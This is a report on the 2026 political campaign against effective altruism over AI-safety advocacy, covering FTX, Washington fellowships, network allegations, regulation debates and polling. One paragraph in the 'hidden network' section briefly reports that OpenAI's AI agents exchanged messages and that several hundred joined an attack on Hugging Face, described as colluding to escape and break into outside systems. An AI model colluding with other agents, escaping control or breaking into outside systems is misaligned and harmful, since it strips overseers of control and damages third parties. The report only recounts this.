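In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name because its followers were prominent among those calling for slower AI development. Their complaints were up to four years old, and most were about advantages the movement had worked hard to gain, such as rich donors, friends in the labs and trained people in government.

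### The donor who went to prison

Until November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's best public example. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, according to The Standard. His FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022, had committed about $160 million by September, and AI risk was one of its main causes. A political committee he financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a candidate from the movement who lost a Democratic primary in Oregon.

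When FTX could not repay its customers, the fund's staff resigned within days, and charities it had funded learned that the money might have been stolen. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of several of the movement's organisations, later agreed to pay nearly $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, an AFP report in Khaleej Times (2026), describes the movement as growing steadily until 2022 and then having several difficult years.

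The fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it embarrassed people who pride themselves on weighing evidence, because they hadn't looked hard enough at their biggest new donor. It also gave critics an example of where calculating the greatest good could lead. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy lets rich people treat their own pursuit of wealth and power as a service to humanity.

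### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December, in *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult*, Bordelon (2023) wrote that the movement's billionaires were pouring money into Washington. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, two of Horizon's senior people had worked at the Georgetown centre that Jason Matheny founded, and Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board.

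Outside groups, including scientific societies, have paid for fellows in Congress since at least the 1970s. Horizon's case was more awkward because its fellows might advise on rules for an industry in which Open Philanthropy's main donors held shares. No public evidence shows that a funder told any fellow what to recommend.

In a 2017 conference speech, Matheny had encouraged effective altruists to take such jobs, calling government posts "low-hanging fruit" and saying that even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* revived the speech in September 2025, quoting an unnamed former defence official who called it a plan to "infiltrate" the government. A spokesperson for RAND, which Matheny ran, replied that he simply wanted talented young people to enter public service. Both descriptions fit the speech, though "infiltrate"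 usually implies secrecy and Matheny spoke publicly.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The 2026 campaign against the movement followed [Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay](Have employees' collective protests changed what the labs do?) calling for a slower pace. DataRepublican recounts in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that right-wing influencers on X suspected an organised effort and began tracing the funding of groups such as METR.

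President Trump responded on 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China (Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" during [their dispute over military AI](Has Anthropic worked as a safety strategy?).

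The following week a memo circulated in the White House. Its author, an outside political adviser to Trump, wrote that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do campaign to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

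The administration said that slowing down would let China win. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) adds that officials feared a fall in the stock market and hoped to discredit worries about AI before they led to laws. But not everyone in the White House shared Trump's view. His chief of staff and treasury secretary had met almost daily for months with colleagues who worried about weak safeguards, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*.

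### Is there a hidden network?

The most detailed case for a hidden network is in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded. Wang argues that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to use the attack on Hugging Face, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government slowdown. He documents these ties:

- Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, one of the two nonprofits that supported the letter, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025.
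- Hedley also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.
- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, donated in April to a political committee that gets most of its money from Public First, which Anthropic funds.
- Encode, the other nonprofit, lists Jaan Tallinn's grant-making programme among its supporters.

These ties show that the organisers know the same people and depend on some of the same donors. Wang infers the plan from these ties and has no message or witness to support it. Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which helps explain how they could reach its employees. The letter's organisers disclosed the nonprofits' support. Campaigners could not have arranged for OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. They could only make use of the attack afterwards, as campaigners on any subject would.

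Some of Wang's details are also wrong or misleading. He writes that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape and break into outside systems, but METR found that about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. He describes the letter as a call to slow AI down, but the signatories asked for the ability to do so. He links Hedley to Bankman-Fried through a $17.9 million grant to Longview, but the fund that made the grant collapsed more than a year before Hedley started working at Longview. Wang also calls Jason Crawford, for whom Adler once worked, a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is better known for promoting technological progress, and in 2021 he asked on the effective altruists' forum why his camp and theirs disagreed.

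The charge does raise a fair concern about money. Because the field relies heavily on one funder, a senator who hears the same warning from five organisations may think they reached it independently when all five have the same backer. This can mislead the senator even if the organisations haven't coordinated, and advisers could prevent it by naming their funders whenever they testify.

### Do safety rules protect the big labs?

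Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses Amodei of wanting a "cartel". In this account, the leading companies got ahead without restrictions and now want to "pull the ladder up behind them" with rules that only they can afford to follow. Sacks told the labs that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission or an exemption from competition law. He suspected them of wanting official approval as protection from lawsuits over harm their products cause.

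Sacks is right that any lab may pause alone. A joint slowdown would also keep the current leaders in front, and regulators could reasonably be suspicious of such an agreement even if it was well intended. His faith in lawsuits is less convincing, because a court acts only after the harm. The threat of damages is also weakest for the worst risks, since no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

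The biggest technology companies are also divided over regulation. The Daily Beast reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a new regulator that the industry would have funded, and that Trump dropped the idea on their advice. If safety rules simply protected large companies, these men should have welcomed the regulator. Sacks still has financial ties to a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. The charge is strongest against licences and private agreements to slow down, and weak against the state laws passed so far, which put their main duties on the largest developers.

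### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers have made this charge for years, and public opinion partly supports it. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9–13 October, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, but only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

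These results show what people worry about, but not whether one worry displaces another. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't measure attention in legislatures, where it may be scarcer because a committee has time for only a few bills.

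Silencing the warnings wouldn't necessarily help people harmed by AI today either. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, points out that the administration's March proposals to Congress left out algorithmic discrimination, transparency and adults' privacy. One of her examples of such discrimination is a hospital algorithm that assigned Black patients less care than equally sick White patients.

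### A party or a cult?

Most effective altruists are on the left, [as surveys have shown since 2019](Where did the movement's political ideas come from?). The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports opponents' claim that the movement hires Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". It also traces Humans First, a pro-Trump campaign for AI safety, back to effective altruists. But the movement's main demand has support in both parties. More than 60 of Trump's supporters signed a Humans First letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. One of them was his former strategist Steve Bannon, who is not regarded as a front for effective altruism. In Congress, the Republican leader of the Senate was working with Democrats on a bill to address AI's worst risks.

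The movement's opponents now make the arguments that the movement began with. Dossier's defense of the freedom to build "without permission" from supposed experts closely resembles what the extropians said in the 1990s. Many of these opponents are libertarians about technology, as Yudkowsky was in 2000.

Trump's own position is hardly libertarian, though. He boasted of his "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Max More distrusted central control even by experts, and would have disliked giving it to one man.

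Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls the movement a "secular cult" that puts calculation above family, country and God. But cults usually have a leader whom members can't safely contradict, and effective altruism has no leader and its members criticise one another in public at great length. The label better fits some groups on the edge of the rationalist scene. Prosecutors have charged people associated with one of these groups, the Zizians, over several killings, but the group had broken with most rationalists years before.

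The Economist took a more serious view in a leader that Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It thought the cult charge "too crude" and credited the movement with predicting AI's rapid progress. But it warned that crude moral arithmetic can make even a small chance of extinction outweigh everything people need today, and that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. The second warning applies to the insider strategy, since the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic trusted themselves more than existing labs, and good intentions don't make such people accountable to anyone else.

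### Did the attacks change minds?

Polls taken during and after the attacks found widespread concern, but the size of the majority depended on how the questions were worded. The Politico figures come from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and the Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Poll of US adults | Question | Answers |
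|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant risk 20%, moderate risk 26% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | How high is the risk of human extinction from AI's growth? | High 33% |

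CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that more people wanted to slow AI than to stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

Forlini suggests that the attacks backfired, because hostility to AI seems to have grown since they began. Her evidence is the Politico poll, but it ran from the day before Trump's posts to the day after, so it can't measure the posts' effect. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of people who thought AI was harming society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, which is within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found little change since March in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

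The attacks therefore didn't noticeably calm the public, and there is no good evidence that they alarmed it further. Coxon's warning and the labs' accidents were in the news at the same time, so any effect of the attacks is hard to isolate. They may have had more effect on Trump's closest supporters. In October, 80 percent of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans. There is no earlier figure to show whether the attacks caused the gap.

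### How effective altruists answered

Some people close to the movement have distanced themselves from it. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". The movement's own organisations have tried to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that the new attention was a chance to open up. He pointed to attendance at the movement's October conference in New York as a sign of recovery.

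Peter Singer at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he replied by citing an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. The estimate is a strong defence of the movement's charity, but the officials were attacking its influence over AI.

Robinson also said it is false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health had received much more of effective altruism's money for many years. That may soon change, because Coefficient Giving is rapidly increasing its spending on AI.
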